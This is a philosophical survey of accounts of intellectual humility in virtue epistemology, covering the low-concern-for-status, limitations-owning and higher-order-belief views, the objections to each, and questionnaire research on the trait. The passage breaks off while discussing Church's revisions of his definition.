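# What intellectual humility is: philosophical accounts from virtue epistemology

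## Intellectual humility as a virtue, and as low concern for status

Intellectual humility is humility in matters of knowledge and belief. People usually ascribe it to someone who readily admits ignorance, takes correction well and does not talk as though every question were closed. Philosophers disagree about what the trait itself is, a dispute that belongs to virtue epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that studies the qualities of good and bad thinkers, such as open-mindedness or carelessness. Virtue epistemologists ask how people ought to think. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, this puts them at odds with W. V. Quine, who suggested that philosophers drop questions about what it is reasonable to believe and take up cognitive psychology, though they are generally happy to borrow psychologists' findings.

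An intellectual virtue is a trait that makes someone a good thinker. Most philosophers in this debate add that it must rest on a desire for epistemic goods, such as truth, knowledge and understanding, so a person who checks her sources only to win a promotion has a useful habit but not yet a virtue. Many also follow Aristotle in placing a virtue between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Intellectual humility would then lie between intellectual arrogance, which is claiming too much for one's own mind, and intellectual servility, which is claiming too little. Not every account places humility between two vices, and whether it belongs there is an important question in the debate.

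Intellectual humility is easier to recognise than to define. In her book *I Don't Know*, Leah Hager Cohen describes a very well-read colleague she calls Mary. When someone mentions a book as if everyone present must have read it, most people who haven't read it narrow their eyes and nod. Mary says, "I don't know that book." Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2017), in *Intellectual Humility*, take her behaviour as characteristic of the trait, and contrast it with the psychologist June Tangney's list of the key elements of humility: an accurate view of one's abilities, a readiness to acknowledge mistakes and gaps in knowledge, openness to new ideas, a sense of one's small place in the world, little focus on oneself, and an appreciation of the many ways other people contribute. The list is plausible, but it doesn't explain why these things belong together or which of them a humble person could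 lack. Whitcomb and colleagues suspect that several items are effects of humility, or separate virtues that often accompany it. They assume that humility has a core, but concede that the concept might be only a loose cluster, in which case there would be little point in asking what humility is.

To test a proposed definition of humility, philosophers ask whether the condition it gives is necessary (nobody is humble without it) and sufficient (everybody who has it is humble). One convincing story about a humble person who lacks the condition, or about someone who has it but isn't humble, counts against the definition. Because the stories are invented and philosophers judge them by intuition, a defender can always dispute the judgment or say that the character has some other fault.

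### Humility as underrating oneself

An older view identifies humility with a low opinion of oneself. Julia Driver revived a version of it from 1989 onwards in her work on modesty, which she considers distinct from humility but closely related. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) presents her view, the modest person believes that she is less good in some respect than she really is. She need not think badly of herself. A superb pianist who thinks she is merely very good would qualify. Driver can base a virtue on a mistaken belief because she counts a trait as a virtue if it generally has good effects, and some mistakes do. Applied to the intellect, the idea is that a humble thinker tends to underestimate her intellectual strengths. This would explain why "I am humble" sounds self-defeating when "I am kind" does not. Humility is itself a strength, so anyone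 who sincerely claims to have it is not underrating that strength, and to that extent is not humble.

Few philosophers of intellectual humility now hold this view. The philosopher Jay Wood, in Big Questions Online's *How Might Intellectual Humility Lead to Scientific Insight?*, points out that nobody would admire a surgeon who entered the operating theatre underrating her skill. Whitcomb and colleagues argue that underestimating one's strengths is neither necessary nor sufficient for humility. Someone who knows her limitations, admits them and tries to correct for them seems humble even if she also judges her strengths accurately. And someone who underrates his strengths may still be clueless about his limitations, or bristle whenever a critic mentions them.

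Without the underestimation account, the oddity of "I am humble" needs another explanation, and Whitcomb and colleagues offer a looser one. They say the sentence is often not odd at all. A patient may say it when a therapist asks her to name her strengths, or an applicant may say it when a job calls for an accurate sense of one's own weaknesses. When the sentence does sound odd, they attribute this to a tension in what the speaker is doing. On their account, humility consists in owning one's limitations, so a person who claims it as a strength also implies that she has weaknesses. We also expect humble people not to advertise their strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues admit that this explanation is less elegant than the underestimation account, but it fits the facts better because it allows for occasions when a humble person can say the sentence without any oddity.

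In his 2012 Big Questions Online essay *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?*, Robert Roberts argues that humility is neither a low opinion of oneself nor an accurate one. He imagines a terrible insurance salesman who tells everyone he is abominable and a brilliant newspaper editor who tells everyone she is glorious. Neither is humble, though both are right about themselves. Roberts thinks that people who keep asking how they rank are too concerned with their own worth, whatever answer they reach.

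### Roberts and Wood's account

Roberts and Wood had built a theory on this thought in a 2003 chapter and then in their 2007 book, *Intellectual Virtues*. They approach humility through its opposites. The book lists fourteen, including arrogance, vanity, conceit, snobbishness, domination, selfish ambition and hyper-autonomy (an unwillingness to depend on anyone else). A complete account of humility would cover them all, but Roberts and Wood think that vanity and arrogance give a fair approximation. They define vanity as "an excessive concern to be well regarded by other people" for the sake of the social importance it brings. Arrogance is a disposition to infer "some illicit entitlement" from one's supposed superiority, and to think, act and feel accordingly. For example, a professor would be arrogant in a small way if he thought his eminence excused him from answering a student's objection.

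Each vice has an intellectual variant, and intellectual humility is the opposite of these variants. As the opposite of intellectual vanity, it is "an unusually low dispositional concern" for the status that people gain when their intellectual community sees them as talented, accomplished and skilled (the 2003 wording, quoted in Church and Barrett's *Intellectual Humility*). As the opposite of intellectual arrogance, it is a disposition not to claim unwarranted intellectual entitlements on the basis of one's supposed excellence. Roberts and Wood add that the humble thinker typically pays little attention to her own standing because she cares so much about knowledge.

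Roberts argues that low concern for status makes people better thinkers because concern for status can stop them from learning from others. Learning requires listening, and a person who takes someone else's superior knowledge as a challenge will be busy showing that he knows just as much. It also requires accepting correction, which is galling to anyone guarding a reputation, especially in public. Roberts's model is the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Alice Ambrose, who attended Moore's lectures on truth, recalled that he would criticise claims from his own earlier lectures as if some anonymous philosopher had made them. Sometimes he announced that he was skipping to a later stage of an argument because he did not know how to get there logically. In Wood's examples from science, snobbish Freudians who look down on behaviourists miss whatever the behaviourists could have taught them, and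 a researcher who insists on being self-made learns less from senior colleagues.

The mechanism is plausible but has not been tested much. Wood says he knows of no empirical research showing that humble scientists achieve more than proud ones, and one of his discussion questions is whether vanity might drive research just as well. It might, at least sometimes, because a scientist who craves a prize has a strong reason to get the answer right. The examples support the narrower claim that a thinker who is protecting her standing will find it harder to take in the particular truths that threaten it.

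### Four test cases

Whitcomb and colleagues reduce Roberts and Wood's account to one condition, a disposition to have an unusually low concern for one's own intellectual status and entitlements, and argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for humility. Their summary is a little rough, because Roberts and Wood's clause about arrogance rules out only *unwarranted* claims to entitlement, so a person can still care about the entitlements she really has. But it is close enough to be worth testing, and their two cases, along with two from Ian Church, have become the standard objections to the view.

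Professor P is an extremely talented philosopher, and knows it. He loves knowledge so obsessively that he has no interest in status. He does not try to impress people and expects no special treatment. Yet when somebody points out a mistake he has made, his default response is to justify it, cover it up or explain it away. Whitcomb and colleagues conclude that he has low concern for status but lacks intellectual humility.

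The story does not include Professor P's reasons. If he hides his mistakes so that colleagues will go on thinking him brilliant, then he does care about status, and the case fails as a counterexample. For the case to work, he needs another motive, such as attachment to his own theories or a habit of contesting every point that he picked up as a student. Roberts and Wood could then reply that his fault is stubbornness or dishonesty, and that they never claimed humility would cure every intellectual fault. Or they could appeal to the rest of their list. Wood counts excessive resistance to criticism among the forms of pride, and he expects it especially from the conceited, who have an unwarrantedly high opinion of their own merits. A conceited Professor P would not count as humble on the full account, even though he does on the approximation.

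Both replies have problems. If Professor P is merely stubborn, then a man who is notoriously bad at admitting his mistakes could still be a model of intellectual humility, which is a strange thing to say. This reply also weakens Roberts's argument for the value of the trait, since ease in accepting correction was one of the main benefits he claimed for it. The appeal to conceit works only if Professor P overrates himself, but in the story he knows that he is very good. The objection therefore seems to show that low concern for status is not sufficient for intellectual humility. How serious a problem this is for the account depends on whether one thinks that admitting mistakes is part of humility or only something that humility makes easier.

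**The woman in the male-dominated profession** tests necessity. She wants knowledge, is aware of her limitations and responds to them well. She also cares about her status, because her profession marginalises people who have none, and she has a family to support: if she stopped caring, she and they would both suffer for it, as she is well aware. Whitcomb and colleagues say that she does not lack humility, and it is hard to disagree. (Some of what makes the case persuasive is that others have stacked the odds against her; humility under oppression is a puzzle in its own right, to which Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2021), in *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity*, later turned.)

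However, she wants status for the safety it provides. Alexander Pruss, in a comment on Roberts's 2012 essay, had already suggested that humble people are unconcerned about status "except perhaps instrumentally", and gave the example of the apostle Paul, who used his Roman citizenship when he needed it. This exception looks right, but it amends the 2003 definition, which refers to low concern for status and makes no exception for people who need it for something else.

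Church (2016), in *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility*, defends a rival view on which humility means accurately tracking how well supported one's own beliefs are. He gives the example of Paul, an acclaimed expert on skin cancer who cares nothing for accolades, and Saul, a medical student who is not very bright and whose rich father in effect bought him his place. Saul is obsessed with status and resents Paul. When they examine a patient's odd mole, Paul thinks it suspicious enough to need further tests, but Saul insists, to be contrary, that nothing is wrong with it. Because Paul is indifferent to his own standing and to Saul's lack of it, he takes the dissent seriously and treats Saul as an intellectual peer. Church considers this too humble, and a vice. He argues that Roberts and Wood's account can't allow for excessive humility, because it treats humility as just the opposite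 of arrogance, with no second vice at the other extreme. He also worries that psychologists who measure humility as the mere lack of arrogance will count servile people as humble, and may then blame humility for those people's low spirits.

Church conflates Paul's *status*, which is what the profession thinks of him, with his *expertise*, which is how likely he is to be right about moles. Someone can be indifferent to status and still know that his judgement on a mole is worth more than a beginner's. Roberts makes this point in the 2012 essay, where his model of humility is Jesus washing the disciples' feet while fully aware of his rank. Church and Barrett themselves note that the humble person on this account is not ignorant of her own excellence. Paul's mistake therefore comes from misjudging the evidence, not from low concern for status, and a vain dermatologist could make the same mistake.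 The structural complaint still holds, however, because a person who thinks far too little of her own mind may be entirely free of vanity and arrogance, and Roberts and Wood then have to explain her fault by something other than a lack of humility.

**Saul the castaway** is the same medical student, now shipwrecked alone on a desert island. With nobody around, he has no status to care about. Church infers that, on the low-concern account, Saul must be humble and cannot be arrogant, even while he tells himself that all his dermatological judgements are true.

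Roberts and Wood can easily answer half of this objection. They speak of a *dispositional* concern, a tendency that may go unexercised for years. Saul is vain if he would seek admiration an hour after his rescue, just as dry sugar is soluble. Church anticipates something like this reply and tells the reader to imagine Saul as alone as necessary. A man who had never had an audience, and had no notion of one, would indeed lack vanity. But it seems he could still be arrogant, if he were certain of everything he thought and let no observation count against it. This is a problem for Roberts and Wood, because they define arrogance through superiority and entitlement, which both require other people. One of Roberts's own examples makes the problem worse, because it describes a fault that a man could have alone on an island. He quotes the physicist Subramanyan Chandrasekhar on great scientists who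 develop "a certain arrogance toward nature" when, having triumphed once, they assume that their way of looking at things must be right.

### From status to self-importance

Roberts and Wood had begun to adjust the account before most of these objections appeared. Their 2003 definition refers to low concern for "status", but the 2007 version, as Whitcomb and colleagues quote it, refers to low concern for "self-importance". In *Humility and the Vices of Pride*, Roberts (2017) builds the theory on self-importance. He now defines humility as the absence of the vices of pride and lists twelve of them in four groups: empty self-display (vanity, pretentiousness), distorted agency (selfish ambition, domination, hyper-autonomy), corrupt entitlement (arrogance, presumption) and invidious comparison (conceit, snobbery, self-righteousness, envy and its gloating counterpart, invidious pride). Each is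 a way of seeking or loving self-importance, by which Roberts means a false sense of one's own importance that shuts a person off from others.

Roberts contrasts this with real importance as a person. Someone who takes his duty seriously when the crowd would rather he didn't, delights in his friends' love, or respects himself in the face of contempt is treating himself as important without being proud in the bad sense. Roberts also grants that the wish for other people's love and respect is a basic human need. Humility comes in degrees. A person with none of the twelve vices is perfectly humble, and one who is well below average in them is still remarkably humble.

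The revision deals best with the woman in the male-dominated profession. On Roberts's new account, a humble person claims only the privileges she really has, and claims them for "essential reasons". He gives the example of a government employee who needs a high-security privilege to do her job. Earning a living and being heard at work are surely reasons of that kind, so the woman in the male-dominated profession can care a great deal about status without seeking self-importance. The theory now implies the exception for instrumental concern with status that the 2003 definition lacked.

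The new version gives a mixed result for Paul. Roberts can now say more clearly that humility is compatible with self-respect, so it gives an expert no reason to treat his own knowledge as worthless. But if humility is the absence of certain vices, nobody can have too much of it, and Roberts accepts this when he calls a person with none of the vices "perfected" in the virtue. The new version therefore will not satisfy anyone who shares Church's intuition that Paul is too humble, and it was not needed to explain the case if Paul is simply bad at weighing opinions.

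It is less clear what Roberts should say about Professor P and Saul. A false sense of one's own importance may not require spectators. Professor P might care nothing for his colleagues' opinion and still need to see himself as a man who does not make mistakes, and Saul might enjoy the same picture of himself alone on his beach. If so, neither man is humble on the revised account. But Roberts says that every vice of pride involves misusing some feature of social life, such as being seen, having rights or competing, so no such vice could be wholly private. He also insists that humility is not an opinion about oneself. To include Professor P and Saul, he would have to loosen the tie to social life. He would then need to explain when a solitary thinker's sense of his own importance is false, which is hard to do without asking how good a thinker he is.

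## Intellectual humility as owning one's limitations

Professor P doesn't care about status but can't admit a mistake, and Whitcomb and colleagues base their own definition on that failing. They see humility as the right stance towards one's limitations, just as proper pride is the right stance towards one's strengths. They propose that intellectual humility consists in "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations".

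Limitations include gaps in knowledge (knowing little about current affairs), mistakes (forgetting an appointment), unreliable faculties (bad eyesight or memory), missing skills (being bad at maths) and flaws of intellectual character (a habit of jumping to conclusions). A limitation counts whether or not the person could have avoided it or can do anything about it now, but she must really have it. If a student asks for help because her teachers have wrongly convinced her that she is bad at maths, she has no such limitation to own, so strictly speaking her request is not an exercise of humility. Whitcomb and colleagues choose this objective definition mainly for simplicity, and say that anyone who prefers to talk about apparent limitations can easily adapt it.

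Attentiveness means that a limitation comes to mind, perhaps only implicitly, when the occasion calls for it. A man with a poor memory for names should remember this limitation when he is about to introduce two guests, but he needn't brood over it. Arrogant people are often oblivious to their limitations, while servile people focus almost entirely on theirs. Attentiveness is not enough for humility, because someone can be aware of a limitation and still fail to own it by denying it, hiding it, shrugging it off or resenting anyone who mentions it.

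### What owning involves

The word "owning" comes from ordinary speech. People in twelve-step programmes talk of owning an addiction, and Whitcomb and colleagues quote a basketball coach who said after a defeat that his whole team had owned its bad game. They analyse owning as four kinds of disposition, concerning belief, behaviour, motivation and feeling. For each kind, they contrast people who are aware of a limitation but don't own it with people who do.

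Whitcomb and colleagues illustrate the role of belief with a newly promoted associate dean who recognises that he is terrible at calculating budgets but, after overspending drastically, blames his staff or the recession. A second dean with the same weakness accepts that he has it and believes that it caused the overspending. Whitcomb and colleagues don't take the example further, but extending it shows why belief alone isn't enough.

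Suppose the dean privately accepts that the overspending was his fault, but tells the provost that his new figures are sound. He is then like the woman in their example for behaviour, who knows she is unreliable at judging people's ages but would never admit it, and insists she is right whenever the subject comes up. Her counterpart admits the weakness and defers to others. For the dean, owning the limitation would mean asking someone competent to check the budget.

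A person might announce at every meeting that he is hopeless with money and carry on as before. The university sophomore in the motivational example behaves this way. He agrees that he can't do maths beyond simple arithmetic, follow elementary logic or construct an essay, but he doesn't care. The student who owns the same weaknesses wants to get rid of them if he can.

Whitcomb and colleagues illustrate the emotional side of owning one's limitations with two people who fail to do it. A prolific philosopher laughs off his loose arguments as a cute quirk, and a woman feels threatened or angry when colleagues point out her mistakes, even supportively. People who own their limitations instead feel dismay or regret about them, and gratitude to colleagues who point them out. A dean who owned his bad budgeting would be sorry about the money and would not resent the accountant who found the error.

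How much of this a person should do depends on the context. A young dean should perhaps take an accounting course, whereas one about to retire could reasonably hand the budget to someone else. Whitcomb and colleagues give no rule for deciding how much a context requires, so two people could accept their definition and still disagree about whether the dean should tell the whole faculty or only the finance office. The definition is more informative about clear failures. In their 2021 chapter on humility and oppression, Whitcomb and colleagues describe owning partly by what it excludes, which is flagrant complacence, systematic concealment and chronic defensiveness.

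### The argument from predictions

The main argument for the account is that a simple definition explains many behaviours. Whitcomb and colleagues list nineteen predictions about how humility affects people, such as making them more ready to seek help and less likely to set unattainable intellectual goals. They argue that someone who is attentive to her limitations and owns them can be expected to behave in these ways, so the definition doesn't need to include each behaviour. They claim only that the predictions are plausible. Finding out whether they are true requires evidence about which traits and behaviours occur together, and nobody had that evidence at the time.

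The nineteen explanations are not equally strong. For example, the account predicts that humility reduces the intellectual side of the self-serving bias, the tendency to take more responsibility for one's successes than for one's failures. Owning a limitation includes believing that its bad results are due to it, so this explanation merely restates part of the definition and lends the account little support. It also covers only half of the bias, since someone could accept all the blame for their failures and still take too much credit for their successes.

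Whitcomb and colleagues' prediction that humility reduces anxiety about one's intellectual limitations is more interesting, because anxiety is not part of the definition. They reason that people who own a limitation have usually accepted it, or at least admitted it, and so no longer have to fear exposure. This is believable, although attending to a weakness for the first time could easily make someone more anxious for a while. They also predict that humble people will be more concerned about their mistakes. The two predictions are compatible if a person can take a weakness seriously without feeling threatened by it.

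Roberts and Wood's account directly implies that humble people seek less recognition and praise. Whitcomb and colleagues need to add that a person who owns her limitations will also notice the limits of her strengths, and will therefore expect less praise for them. This added step is weak, because a chemist may know exactly where her expertise runs out and still badly want a prize for the work she did within it.

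The argument therefore works better for some predictions than for others, and the rival account does better on praise. The argument still has some force, because admitting ignorance, asking for help and setting realistic goals seem to belong together, and a single trait would explain why.

### Humility without open-mindedness

Whitcomb and colleagues also predict that humble people will listen more to those who disagree with them, but they distinguish humility from open-mindedness because the two traits involve different concerns and behaviour. Humble people characteristically care about their own limitations and admit them, whereas open-minded people characteristically care about alternative perspectives and consider them. The two traits often occur together, but a person can have either without the other. For example, someone might eagerly explore rival theories but never admit that she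 can't follow the mathematics.

In a later paper on how to respond to extremist views, Peters and colleagues develop the distinction. They argue that open-mindedness requires serious engagement with other people's ideas and a willingness to revise any belief one already has, while humility requires neither. A scientist working alone can recognise that an experiment has gone wrong and own her faulty design. Someone confronted with a white supremacist can own her limitations without reconsidering whether white supremacists are right.

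Whitcomb and colleagues discuss the example of Daryl Davis in the 2021 chapter. Davis, a Black musician, has gradually persuaded several members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it. He accepts that he can't change a Klansman's mind overnight, and compares the task to losing weight. He is humble about his powers of persuasion without treating the Klan's doctrines as a live option.

The distinction holds, but it is less useful as advice. Peters and colleagues restrict their claim to extremist views that we *know* are false, but extremists also think they have knowledge. People who wrongly think they know something have a limitation they can't yet see, and listening to others is one of the main ways to find it.

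### The trait and the virtue

Roberts and Wood hold that intellectual humility requires a strong concern for knowledge. Whitcomb and colleagues require such a concern only for the virtue of intellectual humility, not for the trait. On their view, anyone who attends to her limitations and owns them has the trait, whatever her reasons. The trait is an intellectual virtue if and only if she does this out of an appropriate desire for truth, knowledge and understanding.

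Whitcomb and colleagues give two examples of people who have the trait of intellectual humility but not the virtue. A greedy manager works for a corporation that values humility, and he needs his employees to rate him highly on it to get the money and promotions he wants. He successfully cultivates the dispositions that make up humility. A student does the same solely for good grades and the economic success they can bring. Whitcomb and colleagues say that both are intellectually humble, but that their motives don't make them better as thinkers.

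In 2021 they added a second requirement for the virtue, good practical judgment about when, towards whom and how to own a limitation. Without it, a person can be humble to a fault, for example by deferring to people who know less. In this version the trait can be excessive, because propriety is required only for the virtue. The 2017 definition had included the word "proper" in the trait itself, so nobody could have too much of it.

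The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini rejects both examples. In *Intellectual Humility as Attitude* (2018), she argues that a purely selfish person can't have even the trait. The manager only needs to *look* humble, and false modesty would be an easier way to do that. If his employees are good at spotting false modesty, he may try to become humble in earnest. But sooner or later he will have a limitation that he can't admit without revealing that he is incompetent. A humble person would admit it and lose the promotion. The manager won't, because he wanted to be humble only to get promoted. Similarly, if students grade themselves for part of the course, the grade-driven student will inflate her mark. Tanesini concludes that neither disposition is stable across situations, as a character trait must be.

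Tanesini thinks the disagreement arises because Whitcomb and colleagues use "admitting" a limitation to mean merely not being in denial about it. This isn't quite fair, since they explicitly include admitting it to others. But if owning a limitation includes telling people when the situation calls for it, then to own his limitations the manager must be disposed to tell people even when it will ruin his prospects. His situation does sometimes call for it, because his ignorance is damaging his department. Tanesini allows that a humble person may keep quiet in front of people who mean her harm, or when strangers haven't asked, but neither exception covers his case.

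Whitcomb and colleagues could reply that people can keep a habit after it stops serving the purpose they formed it for. The manager might find it useful to become so used to candour that he is candid even when it loses him his job. Tanesini expects that some people like him would change in this way, but she thinks their motives would change too, so they would no longer be purely selfish. She may be wrong in a few cases, since a habit can persist without any new motive. But the habit would be fragile in someone who still wanted the promotion above everything else.

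A second reply is that Tanesini requires too much stability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person's humility can vary more between social situations than average humility varies between people. If lapses disqualified people, hardly anyone would be humble. However, unlike an ordinary person's bad days, the manager's lapses occur exactly when honesty would be to the manager's disadvantage, which is when humility would make the most difference.

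Tanesini's objection therefore seems to succeed against these two examples, but it does not follow that the trait and the virtue are the same. A nurse might have no particular love of knowledge but care a great deal about her patients. When she misreads a chart, she reports it because somebody could get hurt, although she may lose her job. She owns her limitations reliably, and her motive is neither selfish nor a desire for truth for its own sake. Tanesini leaves open whether humility requires a non-instrumental concern for epistemic goods, so her argument doesn't exclude the nurse, who is a better example for Whitcomb and colleagues than the greedy manager.

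### Too much self, too little of other people

One objection to this account is that it has the humble person attend to facts about herself, whereas people often describe humility as self-forgetfulness. Whitcomb and colleagues give four replies. First, proper attentiveness to one's limitations excludes obsessing over them. Second, owning them turns a person towards others, because she will defer to them, listen to them and ask for their help. Third, the dispositions involved mostly operate without conscious thought. Fourth, when humility is a virtue, a desire for knowledge motivates it and directs her attention mainly to the world.

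The point about conscious thought is the most convincing. A driver who knows that her car has a blind spot checks it when she changes lanes, but she does not think about it for the whole journey. The appeal to the desire for knowledge helps less, because it applies only to humility as a virtue. A person who owned her limitations only to get ahead might think about herself all day, and Whitcomb and colleagues would still have to call her humble.

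A related complaint is that the account leaves out how humble people treat others. We expect them to be respectful and generous in conversation, not haughty or domineering. Some philosophers, such as Maura Priest in *Intellectual Humility: An Interpersonal Theory* (2017), put this at the centre of their theories. *Developing intellectual humility* (Musholt and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by psychologists and philosophers, describes her as holding that humility involves respecting one's intellectual community and being willing to treat others as partners in the search for knowledge.

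In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) defends the limitations-owning account that he helped to write. He argues that some of the interpersonal qualities associated with humility express other virtues, and that owning one's limitations, properly described, is "robustly interpersonal". The second argument leads him to a considerably broader notion of a limitation.

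It is reasonable to assign some qualities to other virtues. Generosity towards an opponent, for example, probably is generosity. But if a defender could reassign every quality that the account fails to explain, no example could count against it, so the broader notion of a limitation has to explain some of them. Depending on other people for things one can't find out alone might count as a limitation. A doctor can't feel her patient's pain, and if she owns that limitation she will ask about the pain and listen to the answer. This explains listening better than it explains respect, since she could get the information she needs from someone she despises. Peters and colleagues instead describe humility as directed inwards, and treat admitting a limitation to others as something it leads to when other people are present. The two views may be compatible, but defenders of the account have not settled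 how much of humility requires other people.

### The limitations-owning scale

The four philosophers also worked with psychologists to turn the definition into a questionnaire. In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (2018), Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues asked 386 American adults how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 64 statements. They then cut the statements to twelve using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that vary together. Four concern owning one's limitations ("I am quick to acknowledge my intellectual limitations"). Four concern love of learning, which is meant to capture the motive that makes humility a virtue. The last four concern what Haggard and colleagues call appropriate discomfort and are meant to detect servility, so agreeing that one focuses too much on one's intellectual weaknesses, for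 instance, lowers the score.

The same three groups appeared in a second sample of 296 people. Another 612 people completed the scale along with other personality measures. When 322 of them took the scale again about five months later, their two scores correlated at 0.75 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). All participants were American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The table gives some results from the sample of 612 for the whole scale and two of its three parts.

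| Measure | Whole scale | Owning limitations | Appropriate discomfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to experience | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Closed-mindedness | −0.48 | −0.42 | −0.22 |
| Dogmatism | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Assertiveness | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Authentic pride (feeling fulfilled) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Neuroticism | −0.49 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement (an inflated view of oneself) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
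| Narcissism | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Haggard and colleagues emphasise that high scorers are open-minded but also assertive and proud of what they do, as one would expect if humility differs from servility. However, the link with assertiveness comes largely from the discomfort items, which also have the strongest links with low neuroticism and an inflated view of oneself, so they may partly measure emotional security. They also fit the definition badly. Whitcomb and colleagues say that a humble person feels some dismay about her limitations, but people score higher on these items the less discomfort they report, so the philosopher who laughs off his loose arguments would score very high.

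The four owning items are closer to the definition, and they are associated with less closed-mindedness and dogmatism. But they rely on self-report, and Professor P might sincerely agree that he is quick to admit when he is wrong. The whole scale's correlation of 0.49 with self-deceptive enhancement suggests that this is a problem. However, the scale still predicted a little of the variation in openness and closed-mindedness after Haggard and colleagues controlled for self-deceptive enhancement and three rival humility scales.

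Some of Haggard and colleagues' predictions failed. They had expected humble people to be more reflective and less intellectually domineering, but the scale had no significant relationship with cognitive reflection, and its correlation with "social vigilantism", the urge to correct other people's inferior beliefs, was −0.01. Humility may lack these effects, or the scale may not measure humility well enough to detect them.

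Better results could not have shown that the definition is right either. Battaly, Whitcomb and colleagues (2019) explain in *Response* that a philosophical definition has to identify what a thing *is*, not just what it correlates with, so even an unlikely invented case can count against a definition. The questionnaire also presupposes the definition, since the researchers chose the statements to fit it. It can still show whether the parts of the account occur together in real people and whether the predicted effects follow.

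There is some evidence that owning one's limitations too much is a different condition from owning them the right amount. In *Too much of a good thing*, McElroy-Heltzel and colleagues studied servility, understood as over-owning one's limitations, in 94 undergraduates. The more servile students were more prone to a harmful kind of perfectionism. They were also less open and less conscientious, the reverse of what Haggard and colleagues found for humility. The sample is small, but the limitations-owning account predicts this contrast.

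To measure the virtue, a psychologist would have to decide how much attention to one's limitations is *proper*. Musholt and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without controversial assumptions about what is valuable, and they question whether a psychology of humility as a virtue could be value-free. They recommend that researchers state whether they are studying the virtue or a neutral trait. If they are studying the trait, they can test by experiment whether humility benefits people.

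## Intellectual humility as accurate judgement of one's own beliefs

Whitcomb and colleagues hold that owning a limitation takes more than believing that one has it. Allan Hazlett and Ian Church think something close to the belief is enough. For both, a humble thinker is one who correctly judges how good her own beliefs are.

### Believing without vouching for the belief

A woman believes that her train leaves from platform 4. She may also think this belief is reasonable because she saw the departures board, or shaky because she saw the board an hour ago. Philosophers call a view about one's own belief a higher-order attitude. At either level she can believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement, which means considering the question and leaving it open.

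Hazlett (2012), in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*, argues that a person can reasonably believe something while suspending judgement on whether her belief is reasonable. He argues against Richard Feldman's view of disagreement between epistemic peers, who have equally good evidence on a question and are equally good at assessing it. Feldman holds that peers who disagree should each suspend judgement on whether their own belief is reasonable, and that anyone who does so should also suspend judgement on the matter itself. On this view, peers who disagree about God's existence should both become agnostics. Hazlett grants Feldman's first claim for the sake of argument but rejects the second.

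Hazlett separates Feldman's second step from a more plausible principle, that you should give up a belief when you have reason to think that holding it is unreasonable. Suppose you solve a logic puzzle and then learn from a reliable source that your coffee contained a drug that makes most people fail at logic puzzles. You should then stop believing your answer. But Feldman needs it to be wrong to keep a belief even when you have merely left open whether it is reasonable, and the coffee case doesn't show that. Hazlett adds that nobody could know "it's raining, but my evidence doesn't support that", since knowledge requires support, whereas "it's raining, and I suspend judgement on whether my evidence supports that" could be both true and reasonable to believe. Believing that your evidence is bad counts against relying on it, but it is unclear how having no verdict on the evidence could do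 the same.

Hazlett gives the example of Julia, a theist, and Maria, an atheist, who regard each other as peers and have the same evidence. He stipulates that the evidence supports theism, and that Julia has seen this while Maria has misread the evidence because of an anti-clerical prejudice. After a long and fruitless discussion, Julia decides that it would be arbitrary to call her own belief reasonable and Maria's unreasonable. She suspends judgement on that question but still believes in God. Hazlett thinks her belief is reasonable because of the evidence she started with, and her suspension of judgement is reasonable because of her disagreement with Maria.

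Hazlett argues that such mismatches are sometimes unavoidable, even though they look unstable. A chemist called Wendy hears from one colleague that half of her litmus strips are worthless, and from another that the first colleague spreads false rumours. She suspends judgement on the acidity of her solution, and also on whether suspending judgement is reasonable. Feldman might answer that Wendy has no better option, whereas Julia could become agnostic. But it isn't clear that this would help, because if Julia doesn't know which attitude the evidence supports, she doesn't know that it supports agnosticism either.

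A more serious difficulty is that Julia is entitled to keep her belief only because it was reasonable to begin with, and she can't tell whether it was. Maria could go through the same reasoning and feel equally entitled to her atheism. Hazlett admits that he has not shown how both women could reasonably keep their beliefs.

He therefore defines intellectual humility as a disposition to avoid higher-order attitudes that one ought not to have, and to adopt, in the right way and the right situations, those that one ought to have. A dogmatic person overestimates how good her beliefs are, and a timid person underestimates how good hers are. The condition about situations excludes someone who sits at home listing trivial things he knows, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and the condition about the right way excludes someone who suspends judgement only for fear of giving offence. To be humble, Julia must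 stop thinking that she *knows* God exists, but she need not stop believing it.

On this definition, Maria can be as humble as Julia, provided she too stops claiming her belief is reasonable. Her prejudice is a fault in the belief, and humility concerns only her judgement of it. Hazlett accepts that humility may require more than this, such as rethinking one's position or deferring to experts, but he does not accept that it requires peers to change their minds.

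### Church's definition and its revisions

Church starts from the rough idea that humble people value their beliefs as they ought, and revises it four times. He first takes valuing a belief to mean holding on to it, so humility would mean holding each belief as firmly as it merits. In this version, an arrogant person would never change her mind, and a servile person would change it at the slightest challenge.

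He gave this up because of the case of Tim, a hypochondriac. Whenever Tim has a headache, he can't help believing that he has a brain aneurysm. Doctors have scanned his head and traced the headaches to tension in his neck. Tim knows this, and knows that he has no good reason for his belief, but it won't go away. He holds it far more firmly than it merits, yet he doesn't seem arrogant, since he judges the evidence correctly. Church and Barrett give the similar case of a doting mother who admits that the evidence of her son's violent crimes is overwhelming but still can't believe he committed them.

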